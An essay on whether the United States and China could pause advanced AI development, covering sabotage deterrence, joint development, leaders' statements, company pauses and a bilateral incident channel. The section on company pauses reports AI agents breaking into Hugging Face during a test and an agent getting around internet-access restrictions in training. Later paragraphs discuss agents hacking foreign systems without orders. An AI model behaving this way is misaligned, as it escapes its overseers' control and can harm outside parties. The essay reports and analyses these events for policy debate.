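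Sabotaging a large, known site seems feasible. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report warning that an attack on the right component could disable a data centre for months or longer. Many of the critical parts come mostly or only from China and have long waiting lists.

A threat of sabotage deters a rival if it is likely enough to succeed. Suppose the rival gains V by winning and loses C if sabotage stops it, and that sabotage works with probability k. The rival does better to hold back when

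k > V / (V + C)

If V is 100 and C is 50, k has to be above 67 per cent. If V rises to 1,000 and C stays at 50, k has to be above 95 per cent. *The Jackpot Jinx*, an earlier critique by the same writer as *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, gave victory an infinite payoff. With an infinite prize, even a one-in-a-million chance of escaping sabotage would be worth risking any finite punishment, so no threat could deter anyone.

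The author now calls the infinite payoff a mistake, because it makes any chance of winning, however small, outweigh everything else. In the later essay, the prize is astronomically large but finite. The criticism still has force, because a very large V requires sabotage that almost never fails. But the expected value of the prize is lower if the winner might be ruined. With a 15 per cent chance of a ruin four times as bad as winning is good, a victory worth 1,000 is worth 250 on average, and k must be above 83 per cent.

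A state that relies on sabotage doesn't have to trust its rival's promises or know whether the rival wants to dominate it, but it needs to know where the rival's project is and how close the project is to the threshold. This is hardest to find out when the site is small and hidden. The state also has to guess how the rival would respond. If it bombed a data centre because it mistook ordinary work for a bid for dominance, it could start the war it was trying to prevent.

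### Building it together

The essay ends by tentatively proposing that the United States let Chinese firms in and develop AI jointly with China, so that the world as a whole would approach the threshold instead of one country. The author admits in a footnote that this may be a really bad idea.

Joint development would make q less important, because neither state would have to fear losing to a project it partly owned. It might also be safer, since replacing two independent projects with one that is no riskier than either would nearly halve the danger of ruin. But the two states still wouldn't know r, and they might reach a dangerous system sooner by pooling their researchers and chips.

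A partner could also take what it learned and continue in secret. A commenter on *AI 2040* raises this problem about a plan to put Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. If the laboratories discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it, and each could use it without telling the other. The states would therefore still need to look for hidden sites, and even a small site might be enough to build superintelligence.

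Another commenter on the pause essay distrusts governments and companies, and would rather spread AI training among people across borders and social classes. On this view, developing new capabilities in the open makes the race less winner-take-all. Spreading AI development this way might well reduce the prize for coming first, but it would also make a later pause much harder, because many more people would have to keep to it.

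Joint development looks unlikely at present. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that President Trump doesn't want the United States to share its technological lead. The AI company Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and that they have a substantial compute advantage over China. Any state with such an advantage would have to give up some of it to become an equal partner.

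### How politicians and companies have used the arguments

In May 2025, Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* asked Vice President J. D. Vance whether the American government could pause AI if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know. He said that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. This is close to the essay's argument, but Vance put it as a question about China, which verification could help to answer.

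Trump has been firmer. CBS News and the Associated Press reported that in late September 2026 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. But a long lead also makes it safer to pause.

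Anthropic seems to have reasoned this way. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, even if its competitors didn't pause. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over them. Under this rule, Anthropic has to measure its lead but doesn't have to guess whether a close rival would stop. If every company adopted the rule, none would pause in a close race, however dangerous the technology looked.

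The case for restraint gained support that summer. In July, employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment.

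Outside evaluators could reduce doubt about how dangerous a company's systems are and give competitors some reason to believe what the company says about its progress. But evaluators can report only on the companies that admit them, and admitting them doesn't slow anyone down.

### What the company pauses show

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in August and September 2026. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its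 riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again after an agent got around restrictions on internet access during a training run on 20 September. It paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that the company had also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

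These pauses are good evidence that a company in a race can stop for a short time without a promise from its rivals. They also suggest that warning shots can sometimes lead to restraint, at least inside the company responsible. Each company was responding to evidence about its own systems, which bears on r, and didn't first need to establish what its competitors would do.

That is little evidence of whether the United States or China would stop for years. A competitor is unlikely to gain an insurmountable lead in two weeks, so even a company sure its rivals would carry on could stop without much risk. A company that falls behind may lose customers and investors, but its country keeps its independence. American courts and the US government could also make American companies disclose what they are doing, but nobody can compel both the United States and China to do so.

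The companies stopped only some of their work, and outsiders relied largely on what the companies chose to announce. These pauses were not agreements, so they didn't test whether rivals would keep their word. They were also too short to test whether anyone would take advantage of them. A better test would be a pause of a year or more by several competitors, with outside inspectors and a clear rule for resuming if one of them cheated.

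### The dialogue between the United States and China

On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the White House announced a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement didn't specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would share.

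On 10 November, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, The Straits Times reported. He also said the countries would go on competing. Trump and Xi were due to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen during a regional summit on 18 and 19 November, and observers expected them to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

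The arrangement doesn't limit what either country may build, so neither is pausing. It could still reduce doubt about whether a government ordered a cyberattack. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign hospital's computers without orders might look like an attack by the government of the country that built it. That mistake could be especially dangerous if governments rely on sabotage to deter each other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent was a likely reason to use the channel.

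Triolo added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. That threshold would resemble the precursors that people with rival views can agree on in advance. It would give both governments some shared evidence about how often AI systems escape control, which would help them compare their estimates of r.

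They would learn much less about q from the channel, because a government would be very unlikely to use it to report its own secret project. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations between the United States and China allow. He says China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.
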